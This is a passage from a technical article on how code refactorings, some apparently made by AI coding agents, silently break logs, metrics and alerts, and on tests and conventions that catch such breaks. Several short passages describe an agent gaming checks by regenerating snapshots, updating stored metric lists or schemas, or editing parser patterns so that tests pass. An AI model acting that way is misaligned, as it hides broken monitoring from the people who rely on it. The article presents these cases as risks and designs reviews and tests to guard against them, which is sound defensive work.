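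Even the way a limit is written matters, because Prometheus stores the limit as a label. Red Hat tells users to adjust rules that look for a limit of `1` so they also accept `1.0`. Grafana Labs changed its rules for Kubernetes' central server to accept both the Prometheus 2 and Prometheus 3 formats.

### A counter that starts to count something else

In the agent's first version of the payment service, the shared helper counted each payment as two requests. Suppose a reviewer spots this and the agent corrects it, but then sends the service's health checks through the same helper. The service makes 2,000 of these requests a minute to check whether the gateway is reachable.

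```
Before:  50 failures / 1,000 payments                            = 5%
After:   50 failures / (1,000 payments + 2,000 health checks)    = 1.67%
```

The same number of customers can't pay, but the alert doesn't fire because 1.67% is below the 2% threshold. As with the double counting, a search for missing metrics doesn't reveal the problem.

The error grows when the shop is quiet, because the number of health checks stays the same:

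| Payments a minute | Failed payments needed for the alert to fire | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 43 | 43% |
| 40 | 41 | Impossible |

With 40 payments a minute, all of them could fail without an alert if the health checks still succeed, as they might when the gateway is reachable but refuses every charge. If the gateway goes down completely, the health checks fail too, the helper counts them as failures, and the alert fires. A test that only disconnects the gateway would therefore miss the problem.

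The payments per minute shown on the dashboard would jump from 1,000 to 3,000, which might prompt someone to investigate. A reviewer can find the error earlier by listing everything that calls the helper and checking that list against the inventory's assumption that each payment counts as one request. The simplest fix is to leave the counting in `pay()` and move only the error handling.

Moving a counter can also cause false alarms, for example when a helper retries failed charges and counts every failed attempt. If 30 of 1,000 payments fail once and then succeed, and the retries aren't counted as extra requests, the measured failure rate is 3% and the alert fires, although every customer has paid.

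### Errors caught before they are counted

An agent can stop a counter from rising without touching it. In this version of the payment service, the agent has moved the charge into a function that handles its own errors:

```python
def charge(order):
    try:
        gateway.charge(order.card, order.total)
        return True
    except GatewayError:
        return False

def pay(order):
    payment_requests.inc()
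    try:
        gateway.verify(order.card)
        return "paid" if charge(order) else "declined"
    except GatewayError:
        log.error("Payment failed for order %s", order.id)
        payment_failures.inc()
        return "declined"
```

When the gateway refuses a charge, `charge()` catches the error and returns `False`. The customer still gets "declined" and all three functional tests pass. But the error never reaches the `except` block in `pay()`, so the service neither logs nor counts the failure.

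Failed verifications still reach that block. If 5 of the 50 failures are verifications, the measured rate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the alert stays off. The counter keeps rising, so the problem is harder to notice than a missing metric. Comparing the old and new lines that update metrics wouldn't reveal it, because they are identical. When an agent adds or moves error handling, a reviewer has to follow each error from where it occurs to where the program counts it.

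### How Kubernetes removed two labels

In one well-documented case, a change to Kubernetes metrics broke monitors in many organisations. People made the change deliberately and gave notice, so this kind of breakage can happen even under fairly good conditions.

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments, and groups containers into pods. Its metrics for each container's memory and processor use had labels called `pod_name` and `container_name`, while other metrics used different labels for the same things. This made it difficult to combine them in one query. The plan for overhauling the metrics therefore changed the names:

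```
Before: container_memory_usage_bytes{pod_name="shop-1", container_name="web"}
After:  container_memory_usage_bytes{pod="shop-1", container="web"}
```

The plan warned that users might upgrade without updating their alerts and dashboards, "potentially causing incidents to go unnoticed". To reduce the risk, Kubernetes added the new labels in version 1.14 and temporarily kept the old ones. The developers also planned to update a widely used collection of alerts and dashboards, and to provide rules to recreate the old metrics as far as possible.

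In *metrics name changes*, Liggitt (2019) asked whether Kubernetes metrics came with any guarantees, and a colleague replied that they did not. Some maintainers thought users needed at least one release of notice, while others wanted a year, partly because large organisations run several versions at once. Kubernetes has since introduced stability levels for metrics.

One maintainer, Daniel Smith, suggested that when a metric became obsolete, developers could keep it for a while with its value set to zero. Another, Frederic Branczyk, replied that this had already caused confusion elsewhere in Kubernetes, and that a hard break was better than a subtle one that makes operators think everything is fine. His argument works well for charts, where a missing metric leaves a visible gap, but less well for alerts, because an alert whose metric is missing looks the same as one whose condition has not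 been met.

Kubernetes 1.16 removed the old labels in September 2019. The release announcement (Kubernetes, 2019) had a section on "overhauled metrics" but didn't mention the removal. The detailed release notes covered it and told users to update any query that relied on the old labels.

### What broke and how users found out

Nine days after the release, a developer at Red Hat noticed that OpenShift's metering component, which records how much computing power programs use, was no longer importing memory and processor data for containers. Other data still arrived. Zibolski (2019), in *Metering operator importing 0 container cpu/memory usage metrics in 4.3*, ran the queries directly and found that they worked in OpenShift 4.1 and 4.2 but returned nothing in 4.3. The relevant part of one query was:

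```
container_memory_usage_bytes{container_name!="POD", container_name!="", pod!=""}
```

The query already used the new `pod` label but still relied on `container_name`. Its second condition required `container_name` not to be empty. Prometheus treats a missing label as empty, so once `container_name` was gone, no series met the condition. Without that condition, the query would have returned data, including the "POD" entries that the first condition was meant to exclude, and the total could have been wrong without any missing data to reveal the error.

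OpenShift's own monitoring had the same problem. Gier (2019) reported in *update rules in cluster-monitoring-operator to reflect chages to container and pod metric* that its recording rules still used the old labels. A recording rule is a stored query that saves its result as a new metric, so an alert built on that metric can lose its data even if the alert never mentions the old label. A colleague wrote that OpenShift 4.3 could not ship without the fix. The developers found both problems before release. Example queries in the Red Hat documentation also needed updating.

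Other users discovered the change only after upgrading. GitLab's *K8s 1.16 breaks default monitoring dashboard* reported that charts supplied with GitLab, a software development platform, stayed empty on Kubernetes 1.16. In 2020, a user called clse ran the same dashboard on two almost identical installations. It listed each pod's resource use on version 1.15 but not on 1.16.9. A Kubernetes command still showed the pods' resource use, so the measurements seemed fine. Another user pointed to the release notes, and replacing `pod_name` with `pod` in the query fixed the dashboard.

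Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, dealt with the change before upgrading its main systems. The old and new versions were going to run side by side for some time, so a dashboard that used only one set of labels would have been blank for some of them. According to JMeybohm (2021), in *Kubernetes 1.16 dropped deprecated cadvisor metric labels pod_name and container_name*, the team used a script to rewrite the queries in its dashboards, which it had estimated at about 40. In simplified form, the new queries looked like this:

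```
container_memory_usage_bytes{pod_name=~"shop.*"}
or container_memory_usage_bytes{pod=~"shop.*"}
```

Most dashboards then worked with both versions, though a few details didn't, such as chart legends that no longer showed pod names for the older systems. The team had used the same method when metric names changed earlier, and nearly every chart on one dashboard still contained an `or` from then.

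Some of these reports began with an empty chart or a missing import, and others began when someone found old labels in rules, documentation or dashboards. None describes an outage that an alert missed, but the same releases could have disabled many alerts without anyone reporting it, because nobody has a reason to look at an alert that has lost its data. When a change breaks one chart, a reviewer has good reason to check every alert that uses the same metric.

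## Testing logs, metrics and alerts before a change is merged

Many of the people whose monitors broke in the fail2ban and Kubernetes cases found out after an upgrade. A team with access to both the program and its monitors can look for such damage before merging a change, using any of four tests. These range from a quick comparison of source code to causing a real failure and waiting for the alert. Nobody appears to have measured how many telemetry problems each test catches, so the descriptions below rely mainly on how the tests work and on the payment service example.

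### Whether developers already test telemetry

The little evidence available suggests that most developers don't test logs, metrics and alerts before merging a change. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes a Google tool that makes small faulty changes to code and checks whether any test fails. The tool doesn't change logging statements, because developers rarely test them outside the code of logging systems. For example, it would not turn a minus into a plus in a logged duration, even though the logged value would then be wrong. A high score from such a tool therefore gives no information about telemetry.

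Google's engineers also judged that faults planted in logging statements usually don't lead to useful tests. Their judgment is reasonable for a debugging message nobody reads, but not for a message that triggers an alert.

According to an opinion piece on DZone, developers avoid testing log output because they don't regard logging as part of what a function is supposed to do and find it awkward to capture log messages in a test. This is weak evidence, since the piece relies on a few comments from programmers.

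### Comparing the source code

The cheapest test doesn't run the program at all:

1. List every logging statement in the old version, with its level, fixed text, variables and logger name.
2. List every metric, with its type, labels, unit and any histogram buckets.
3. Make the same lists for the new version and compare them.
4. Look up each difference in the inventory of monitors.

To find logging statements, Ouatiti and colleagues searched for keywords. Shang and colleagues used syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, because a text search makes it hard to track how a statement changes. In the payment service, the comparison would show:

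```
- ERROR  "Payment failed for order %s"
+ ERROR  "Gateway call failed: step=%s order=%s"
  payment_requests   no change
  payment_failures   no change
```

This test covers error handling that normal runs never reach, so it would have found PostgreSQL's change from "can't" to "cannot". It also finds differences that a reviewer could easily overlook. *Studying and Detecting Log-Related Issues* (2018) describes a Hadoop logging statement that was missing a single dot, which caused log analysis tools to fail. The issue received "Blocker" priority.

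But the comparison shows no change in the two counters, even though the agent's helper function counts each payment twice. It also misses an error that the program catches before reaching the line that counts it, because that line hasn't changed. And it can miss names that the program builds only at runtime, such as the name of a logger that is named after its class.

### Comparing what the two versions emit

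The team can find those problems by running both versions on the same workload and comparing their output. The functional tests can be the first workload. One of the payment service's three tests includes a refused charge, and both versions pass it. If the team records the logs during that test, it will see that the failure message has changed.

*AL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that write logging statements, uses a similar method. It replaces a program's logging statements with the tool's versions, reruns the same unit tests and compares the logs. Its measures include how often the new code writes a message where the original wrote none, and how often it writes nothing where the original wrote a message. These two measures would also suit a refactoring.

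Here is an invented comparison for a larger version of the payment service. During the run, the old version emits 40 log templates and the new one emits 39. The totals suggest that only one message has changed, but four of the old templates are missing:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 36 | 36 |
| Rephrased | 3 | 3 |
| Gone | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 39 |

An automatic comparison would report four missing templates and three new ones. To pair the rephrased messages, the reviewer can use the source comparison, which shows which statement replaced which. The inventory lists known readers for 12 of the 40 old templates, and two of the four affected templates are among them:

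| Old template | New template | Known reader |
|---|---|---|
| `Payment failed for order N` | `Gateway call failed: step=S order=N` | Customer-support parser |
| `Refund N sent` | None | Nightly count of refunds |
| `Retrying in N seconds` | `Retrying gateway call in N seconds` | None |
| `Loaded N tax rates` | `Tax rates loaded: N` | None |

The agent changed 4 of the 40 templates (10%), including 2 of the 12 with a known reader (17%). The reviewer should ask the agent to restore the old text of those two, or have the team update its monitors before the release. The other two may have readers that the inventory missed, so restoring their old text is safer if the agent had no particular reason to reword them.

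The team should also compare how often each message appears and the value of each metric. The agent's double counting would make `payment_requests` twice as high for the same payments. In a workload where only charges fail, the failure count would drop to zero if the program caught the error too early.

The main weakness of this test is its low coverage. When Shang and colleagues ran Hadoop and PostgreSQL, fewer than 10% of the logging statements produced a message. A run can also pass every check and still leave some telemetry untested. All 158 checks passed in a full run of INFTF's *Telemetry Validation Suite for xrpld*, which tests a cryptocurrency server, but the developers had dropped one trace step from the comparison because their workload could never trigger it.

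Weaver, a tool from the open-source telemetry project OpenTelemetry, can measure this gap. A team first describes its telemetry in a file called a registry, as OpenTelemetry's *Observability by Design* explains. Weaver's `live-check` command then compares the program's real output with the registry and reports how much of the described telemetry the tests produced. SCALE's conference slides *Your Telemetry Has a Story* (2026) include the command in a demonstration.

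An agent could make this check pass by changing the registry along with the code, so the reviewer should also run Weaver's command for comparing two versions of a registry.

### Handling timestamps, random identifiers and order

Two runs of the same version produce different logs because timestamps and identifiers change, so a plain text comparison would mark almost every line as different.

Shang and colleagues dealt with this in four steps. Their method replaces values that look variable with placeholders, groups lines by their number of words and placeholders, and merges matching lines into one template. It then compares the templates in each group to find variable values that the first step missed. In their example, this reduces 11 lines to six templates. Two of the lines become one:

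```
time=3, JVM, TaskID=01A   }
time=5, JVM, TaskID=077   }  →  time=$t, JVM, TaskID=$id
```

The method's precision and recall were above 80% but not perfect on the commercial system's logs, so some of the differences it reports may come from its own errors.

A team can avoid some of this work by giving the program a fixed clock and starting its random number generator from the same value each time. It can also run the old version twice and compare the two logs. Any difference between them is noise, which the team can filter out when it compares the old version with the new one.

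A service that handles many requests at once may write their messages in a different order on each run, so the team usually only needs to count how often each template appears. But some monitors depend on order, such as a script that measures the time between "payment started" and "payment finished", or a detector like DeepLog, which predicts the next message. For these monitors, the team should group the messages by request and compare the order within each group.

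Placeholders can also hide real changes. If the comparison replaces every number with `N`, it can't show that a value has changed from kilobytes to bytes. Replacing only times and identifiers is safer, because it keeps other numbers, log levels, logger names and program names. Even this can hide a change in timestamp format, which matters if a parser depends on it. Running the parser on the unedited log is the simplest way to check.

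### Replaying the output through real parsers and alert rules

For this test, the team sends the new version's output to copies of the monitors that will read it after release. If the customer-support parser extracts 30 order numbers from the old log and none from the new one, the reviewer can see that the change broke the parser without having to judge whether the new wording is close enough to the old.

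In a test, the log should reach the parser by the same route as in production. In the FreeBSD case, fail2ban's new patterns matched the log when a user tested them directly, but fail2ban itself had no file to read.

To test metrics, the team can set up a separate Prometheus server, load the production alert rules and have the server collect metrics from the new version. If the team has saved the metrics in a file, Prometheus' command-line tool `promtool` can send them to the server. Debian's manual page says the command for this is only for testing.

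This test needs an environment that resembles production. According to Ubuntu's *Building a dry-run mode for the OpenTelemetry Collector*, most organisations don't have one, especially for monitoring. Without one, the test can miss a problem in the software between the program and its monitors. If that software renames a field in production but not in the test, the test may pass when the monitors would fail in production, or fail when they would work.

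### Why unit tests for alert rules can miss a renamed metric

`promtool` can also run unit tests for alert rules, and a reviewer might assume that these would detect a renamed metric. They don't, because the person who writes the test also invents the data. In the format that Prometheus' *Unit testing for rules* describes, a test for the payment alert could look like this:

```yaml
rule_files:
  - alerts.yml
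tests:
  - interval: 1m
    input_series:
      - series: payment_requests
        values: '0+1000x10'
      - series: payment_failures
        values: '0+50x10'
    alert_rule_test:
      - eval_time: 10m
        alertname: PaymentsFailing
        exp_alerts:
          - exp_labels: {}
```

The value `0+50x10` means the counter starts at 0 and rises by 50 a minute for ten minutes. The test therefore simulates 1,000 payments a minute, of which 50 (5%) fail, and passes only if the alert fires.

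Suppose an agent renames `payment_failures` to `gateway_failures` in the program. The test still passes because both the rule and the invented data use the old name, but the alert can no longer fire in production. Cloudflare's *Monitoring our monitoring* (2022) notes that these tests are mostly useful for checking a query's logic and don't show that a metric has disappeared.

Google's *Monitoring* recommends testing at three levels:

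- The program's metrics change as expected under certain conditions.
- The rules produce the expected alerts.
- The alerts reach the right destination.

The tests at each level can pass even when the levels don't fit together. For example, a test of the program might confirm that `gateway_failures` rises when a payment fails, while the `promtool` test confirms that the alert works with `payment_failures`. The team can catch this mismatch by generating the input data for `promtool` from metrics that the new version has emitted.

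Tests on historical data have the same weakness. Packt's book excerpt *Unit-testing alerting rules* reports that people often test an alert by running its query over the period of a past incident. The stored data still has the old metric names, so this test still passes after a refactor renames the metric and breaks the alert.

Airbnb's *It Wasn’t a Culture Problem* describes a much larger system of this kind, which runs proposed alert rules on historical data and shows when they would have fired. InfoQ (2026) reported that engineers can now test alerts in seconds instead of weeks. Airbnb used the system to move about 300,000 alerts to Prometheus. Because it is designed to test new rules on historical data, a team that wanted to test a refactoring this way would have to supply metrics from the new version and run the existing rules on them.

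Airbnb warns that a chart may not show a brief spike that sets off an alert, because charting tools often show fewer data points than the alert rule evaluates. The team should test alerts with Prometheus' own rule engine, as Airbnb did.

### Checking that the metrics in a rule exist

Cloudflare wrote pint to find rules that refer to missing metrics. According to Cloudflare's *promql/series*, pint runs each rule's query on a real Prometheus server. If the query returns nothing, pint looks up each metric separately and checks whether it ever existed, whether it has disappeared, and whether it has the labels and values the rule's query uses. By default, it searches the last seven days.

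Teams can easily run this check in a way that misses a refactoring. For pull requests, pint has a mode that tests only modified rules, so if an agent renames a counter only in the program, pint skips the rules that use it. And if pint checks the production server before the release, it will find the old metric, because the old version is still running.

The team should therefore run pint on all the relevant rules, using a test server that has collected metrics only from the new version. It is best to start with an empty server, because by default pint reports a metric that has disappeared only if it has been missing for at least two hours. If the server collected the old version's metrics an hour earlier, pint could miss the problem.

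Some warnings will be false, because a series such as `http_errors_total{code="500"}` may not exist until the first such error occurs. When the Tor Project, which develops anonymity software, ran new pint checks against its production server, one warning was about a rule that looked for messages at ERROR level. No such series had existed for a week, which could have meant that there were no errors or that the label was wrong.

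The program can solve this by creating these series at startup with a value of zero. The team can also run pint on both versions and look only at new warnings.

pint doesn't warn about some problems. It skips metrics with the fallback `or vector(0)`, so it would miss a renamed counter when the rule uses zero in place of the missing data. It also can't detect double counting, because the metric still exists.

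### Causing a failure and waiting for the alert

The most expensive test is fault injection. It checks the whole path from a failure to the person who should hear about it:

1. Start the new version in a test environment with the production alert rules, and send it a steady stream of requests.
2. Wait until the metrics have settled and no alert is firing.
3. Cause a fault that an important alert is meant to detect.
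4. Check that the right alert fires and reaches the right person.
5. Remove the fault and check that the alert stops.
6. Do the same with the old version, to confirm that the test works.

The choice of fault matters. The obvious test for the payment service is to disconnect the gateway, but this would miss three of the four faulty changes described earlier. The table shows the failure rate that the alert rule calculates for each version at 1,000 payments a minute, and whether the alert fires at its threshold of 2%:

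| Version | Gateway disconnected | Gateway refuses 3% of charges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100%, fires | 3%, fires |
| Failure counter renamed | No data, silent | No data, silent |
| Each payment counted as two requests | 100%, fires | 1.5%, silent |
| Health checks counted as payments | 100%, fires | 1%, silent |
| Charge errors caught before counting | 100%, fires | 0%, silent |

Disconnecting the gateway makes every request fail, so even a badly distorted failure rate exceeds the threshold. A true failure rate just above the threshold reveals all four problems, and the team can produce one with a simulated gateway that refuses three of every 100 charges.

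The fault also has to last long enough to trigger the alert. The payment alert uses the average of the last five minutes, so after two minutes of 3% failures the measured rate is 1.2%. It takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds to reach the 2% threshold, and the rule then waits two minutes before it fires. If the fault is too short, the alert might not fire in either version, and the team could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

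*Continuous Observability Assurance in Cloud-Native Applications* (Borges and Werner, 2025) describes OXN, a tool that automates much of this. OXN starts an application, simulates its users, injects faults and records whether the monitoring detects them. In their demonstration, Borges and Werner delayed network traffic in an online shop made up of 20 services. Each run lasted ten minutes, and the fault was present for two of them.

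The delay was hard to see when the system recorded 1% of traces, but easier at 5% and 10%, which used 3.05% and 5.33% more processor time, respectively. Borges and Werner compared monitoring settings rather than versions of a program, but OXN's method would also suit a refactoring. They call the demonstration preliminary and had no data from real incidents.

They also suggest turning the fault behind each incident into a repeatable test. This would help with refactoring, because the team would know that the fault can happen and could check that every later version still reports it.

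Teams can run such tests automatically. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review, describes tools that inject faults when a team builds or deploys a new version. The team then compares the telemetry with a baseline. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), another review, recommends injecting faults to check that alerts work, starting with faults that can affect only a small part of the system.

Fault injection covers only the faults that somebody thought to include. Each one takes several minutes, so a team may only have time to test the monitors at the top of the inventory. If an alert doesn't fire, the refactoring isn't always the cause. Most of the 13 kinds of fault that Tao and colleagues injected left no specific sign in the logs of newly written systems, so the old version has to go through the same test.

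### Tests that fail after every harmless edit

Some developers object that tests of log output create more work than they save. A test that compares the log word for word with a stored copy fails whenever someone corrects a spelling mistake in a log message. People then get used to replacing the stored copy without reading the differences.

Experience with snapshot tests supports this objection. A snapshot test saves a program's output and fails if the output later changes. Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, surveyed 60 experienced developers, who named these problems among others:

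| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Results are hard to review or interpret | 28.3% |
| Tests fail when nothing is wrong | 21.7% |
| It is easy to ignore a problem or update a snapshot by accident | 16.7% |
| Results vary, for example because of timestamps or random identifiers | 10.0% |

One respondent wrote that large snapshots end up being "ignored or updated without thought". In the same study, however, test suites with snapshot tests detected about 1.3 times as many planted faults as those without. The projects were written mainly in JavaScript, and the developers found these tests most useful for catching program errors and user-interface problems, so the figures may not apply to logs.

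An agent whose task is to make all the tests pass can do so even more easily by regenerating the expected output. In Jest, the testing tool that the study examined, this doesn't require editing the test. If someone deletes a stored snapshot, Jest's standard snapshot test saves a new one and checks nothing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, has a category for test changes that only adapt to the new code, such as an updated snapshot. But nobody appears to have measured how often agents make such changes to telemetry tests.

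A better approach is to test the monitor's verdict instead of the text. For the payment service, such a test could look like this:

```python
def test_support_finds_failed_order():
    log = run_payment(order=1042, gateway="refuses charge")
    assert support_parser(log) == [1042]
```

Here `support_parser` uses the same patterns as the real parser. The expected result is the order number that customer support needs, so a reviewer would immediately see that something was wrong if an agent changed it to an empty list. The two kinds of test respond differently to the same edits:

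| Edit | Test of the exact text | Test of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add `step=charge` to the end of the failure message | Fails | Passes |
| Correct the spelling of a message nobody reads | Fails | Passes |
| Replace the failure message with "Gateway call failed" | Fails | Fails |
| Reword a message that an engineer searches for by hand | Fails | Passes |

As the last row shows, testing the verdict protects only the monitors the team has listed, while comparing the text covers every message in the run. A team can use both, blocking the merge when a verdict fails and showing the reviewer the text differences only for information.

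An agent could still make the verdict test pass by changing the parser's patterns in the test environment. To prevent this, the test should load the patterns from the production settings, and the monitor's owner should have to approve any change to those patterns.

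## Conventions that make logs and metrics an agreed interface

Tests can show that a change broke a monitor, but a convention is meant to prevent the break. The people who write a program and the people who monitor it agree in advance which parts of its telemetry will stay the same, so developers and agents can change the rest more freely.

### Event identifiers and structured logs

The customer-support parser in the payment example depends on wording because the log line has nothing else to match. A developer can fix this by giving each kind of event an identifier that is separate from the message. In a structured log, the program writes each entry as a set of named fields:

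```
{"time": "2026-12-01T14:03:22Z", "level": "ERROR",
 "event": "payment.failed", "order_id": 1042,
 "message": "Payment failed for order 1042"}
```

The parser now selects entries whose `event` is `payment.failed` and reads the order number from `order_id`. If an agent rewords the message to "Gateway call failed", the parser still finds order 1042, but an engineer who searches for the old words would miss the entry.

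Field names and their values also have to stay the same. OpenSSH's entries in the Linux journal had named fields, but fail2ban still missed some entries when the value of one field changed from `sshd` to `sshd-session`.

*Day5：Weaver 上手，schema 是團隊共識* (雷N, 2026) describes an AI agent that reported no warnings in a log that contained 60. It had searched for `level="WARN"`, but the system stored the value as `warn`, and nobody had written down the permitted values anywhere the agent could look. A schema lists each event's fields, their types, their permitted values and whether they are required.

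A test can check every entry the program writes against the schema, and fail if `order_id` is missing or has become text. But it can't detect an event written at the wrong time. If the agent's shared helper wrote `payment.failed` after a failed health check, the entry would still match the schema.

### Names that don't come from the code

Some programs build the name of a metric from the name of a class, so renaming the class renames the metric:

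```python
# The metric's name follows the class
failures = new_counter(PaymentService.__name__ + "_failures")

# The metric's name is fixed
failures = new_counter("payment_failures")
```

The same applies to loggers. In Java, a logger created with `getLogger("com.shop.payments")` keeps its name when an agent moves the class to another package, but the name of one created with `getLogger(PaymentService.class)` changes with the package. Class names help engineers find where a message came from, which is one reason to follow Logback's recommendation and name most loggers after their classes, with fixed names only for those that a monitor or log setting depends on.

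Fixed names are also easier to check, because a tool can read them from the source code without running the program, and Kubernetes relies on this.

### Kubernetes' stability levels

Each of Kubernetes' own metrics has a stability level that shows how far users can rely on it. The design proposal, *KEP-1209* (2019), lists only three metrics as stable: the number of requests to the central server, the duration of those requests and the number of objects the server stores.

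At first, a Kubernetes metric could only be alpha or stable. *KEP-3498* (2022) proposed two more levels, internal and beta. The waiting times in the table come from the current Kubernetes documentation, last updated in April 2026.

| Level | What users can rely on | When developers can hide the metric after deprecating it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Nothing | At any time |
| Alpha | Nothing | In the same release |
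| Beta | Developers may add labels but not remove them | After one release or four months, whichever is longer |
| Stable | The name, type and labels stay the same | After three releases or nine months, whichever is longer |

When Kubernetes developers deprecate a metric, they add a note such as "(Deprecated since 1.15.0)" to its description to announce that it will be removed, but the metric keeps working. Later they hide it, and Kubernetes stops publishing it unless an administrator turns it back on with a command-line flag. The flag works for one release, and then the metric is removed. A stable metric deprecated in version 1.29 can be hidden in 1.32 at the earliest.

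A deprecation notice in a metric's description has no effect on alert rules. A rule that uses the metric keeps working until the metric is hidden, and then its query returns nothing. The waiting period therefore helps only users who search their rules for deprecated metrics before it ends.

The guarantees also have gaps. Kubernetes (2021) allows developers to add or remove values of an existing label, even on a stable metric. If the payment service followed the same policy, a developer could change `country="DE"` to `country="Germany"`, and an alert that selects the old value would stop working. Adding a new label can also silence an alert that evaluates each time series separately, although *KEP-3498* says that existing alerts and queries on beta metrics will continue to work because labels can only be added.

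The policy doesn't cover some metrics. The labels that Kubernetes 1.16 removed belonged to container metrics, which Kubernetes publishes at a separate address. According to the current documentation, metrics at that address don't have the same lifecycle, so users who lost their charts in 2019 can't count on these levels to prevent a repeat.

### How Kubernetes checks its stable metrics

An automatic check enforces the guarantees before developers merge a change:

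1. A tool reads the source code and finds every metric whose level carries a guarantee. Kubernetes' *instrumentation command* describes how it extracts each metric's name, type and labels.
2. The tool writes these to a file, and a Kubernetes script compares the file with a stored list.
3. If there is any difference, the check fails.
4. A developer who intended the change runs another script to update the stored list and includes the new list in the pull request. According to Kubernetes, the group responsible for telemetry, SIG Instrumentation, then has to review it.

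Like other comparisons of source code, the check can't read metric names that a program assembles while running. Developers have to class metrics with such names as internal, with no guarantee of stability. A stable metric needs an explicit name.

Anyone can update the stored list with one command, and an agent could do so just to make the check pass. Protecting the metric therefore depends on the review in the last step. The tooling is still in use, and Kubernetes' *Generating Reference Documentation for Metrics* for version 1.36 tells maintainers to build the public list of metrics with it.

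### OpenTelemetry's shared names

Kubernetes' levels cover one system's own metrics, but OpenTelemetry, whose libraries many programs use to emit telemetry, publishes names that any program can use. Its semantic conventions specify the names of trace steps, the types and units of metrics, and the names, types, meanings and valid values of attributes (named values attached to telemetry, much like labels). For example, any program that records the method of a web request should call it `http.request.method`. An agent that refactors the program then has no reason to invent another name, and a reviewer can look up the right one.

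However, the conventions change. OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Schemas* describes how coupling between the conventions, the programs that emit telemetry and the systems that read it makes it hard to change any of them independently. The conventions were at version 1.43.0 in July 2026, according to ClickHouse, and only part of the catalogue is stable. OpenTelemetry's January update of its JavaScript package to version 1.39.0 changed no stable names but deprecated 19 unstable ones. One of these, a metric for the duration of calls between programs, got a new name and a new unit. A team should check that a name is stable before building an important alert on it.

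### Renaming with dual emission

The largest renaming so far came in 2023, when OpenTelemetry declared its conventions for web requests (HTTP) stable. By the count in Honeycomb's *Migrate to Stabilized OpenTelemetry HTTP Semantic Conventions*, it changed 17 attributes. OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic convention stability migration* lists the changes, which include these:

| Old name | New name | What else changes for a monitor |
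|---|---|---|
| `http.status_code` | `http.response.status_code` | Nothing |
| `http.method` | `http.request.method` | Unusual methods appear as `_OTHER` by default |
| `http.target` | `url.path` and `url.query` | One value becomes two |
| `http.server.duration` | `http.server.request.duration` | Milliseconds become seconds, with new histogram buckets |

OpenTelemetry used dual emission, which means sending a signal under its old and new names for a period so that monitors can move over. A setting called `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` controls it:

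```
not set     old names only
http/dup    old and new names
http        new names only
```

Upgrading a library that has this setting changes nothing by itself. The team then switches on both sets of names, moves its monitors to the new ones, and switches off the old ones. OpenTelemetry required the maintainers of each library to support the old major version, if only with security fixes, for at least six months after that version began to offer both sets. OpenTelemetry announced in *HTTP semantic conventions declared stable* that it intended to handle later renamings in a similar way.

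The transition is temporary. OpenTelemetry announced in the release notes for its Go libraries that the libraries could no longer send only the old names, and that the next release would drop the setting.

Changing a metric's unit is safer if its name changes too. If the metric keeps its old name, an alert with a threshold in milliseconds could fail to fire while its data looks healthy. If the metric gets a new name, the alert still won't fire, but a tool such as pint can report that the alert's metric is missing.

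Honeycomb, a monitoring company, told its customers to check their alerts, service targets, calculated fields, dashboards, saved queries and rules for which data to keep. Its guide gets one of the new names wrong, giving `http.request.status_code` where the official list has `http.response.status_code`, so a query copied from the guide would find nothing.

In the payment service, dual emission for a renamed counter takes one extra line:

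```python
payment_failures.inc()    # old name, keep until the alert has moved
gateway_failures.inc()
```

While both counters exist, the team can run both the old and new alerts and check that they fire at the same times. The overlap has to be longer than the longest period any query covers, so a monthly report needs a month of data under the new name. It is better to end the overlap when no known monitor uses the old name than on a fixed date. Kubernetes published its old and new container labels together before it removed the old ones, and many queries still broke.

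Log messages need more care, because if the service wrote both the old and the new failure message at ERROR level, the weekly error report would count every failed payment twice. In a structured log, the program can avoid this by writing one entry that contains both the old and the new fields.

### Checking a schema with Weaver

Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for comparing a program's telemetry with a registry, also works with names that a team defines itself. An entry for the payment service could look like this:

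```yaml
groups:
  - id: metric.payment_requests
    type: metric
    metric_name: payment_requests
    instrument: counter
    unit: "{payment}"
    stability: stable
    brief: Rises by one for each payment, whatever its result.
```

The `registry check` command tests the registry against a set of rules. OpenTelemetry's rules for its own registry forbid removing a definition, changing a type or unit, lowering a stability level, or changing an existing permitted value. A team can add its own rules.

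This command and `live-check`, which checks the program's actual output, catch different mistakes. If an agent renames `payment_requests` only in the code, `registry check` passes because the registry hasn't changed, but `live-check` finds a metric that the registry doesn't define. If the agent renames it in both the code and the registry, only a comparison with the previous registry shows that the old name was removed. A failure in either check therefore needs to block the merge.

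Weaver can also generate code from the registry, as SCALE's slides show for Python. The program then takes each metric's name from a generated file, so an agent that renames variables elsewhere doesn't change the name that monitors use.

Weaver is still changing quickly. 雷N used version 0.25.1 in August 2026 and warned that other versions might produce different output, so a team that uses Weaver to block merges should choose one version and upgrade it deliberately. The project also accepted a second version of its schema format in May 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). A month later, Datadog reported that OpenTelemetry's Collector, which receives and forwards telemetry, now supported it.

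### A counter with the right name and the wrong meaning

In the registry entry above, the line after `brief` describes what the counter counts. People can read this description, but Weaver doesn't compare it with the code. The agent's first version of the payment service increments `payment_requests` twice per payment, but the counter's name, type, unit and labels are all still correct.

A small test can turn that sentence into something a computer can check:

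```python
def test_failed_payment_counts_once():
    run_payment(order=1042, gateway="refuses charge")
    run_health_check()
    assert metric("payment_requests") == 1
    assert metric("payment_failures") == 1
```

Double counting makes the first number 2. If the program catches the error too early, the second is 0. The health check is there because an agent might send it through the same helper, which would also raise the first number to 2.

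The table shows which of the faulty changes to the payment service each check would catch. It assumes the team has a stored list of metrics like the one Kubernetes uses, and the test run for Weaver includes a failed payment.

| Change | Stored list | Weaver | Counting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure counter renamed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `country` label dropped | Yes | Yes, if the schema requires the label | No |
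| Each payment counted as two requests | No | No | Yes |
| Health checks counted as payments | No | No | Yes |
| Charge errors caught before counting | No | No | Yes |

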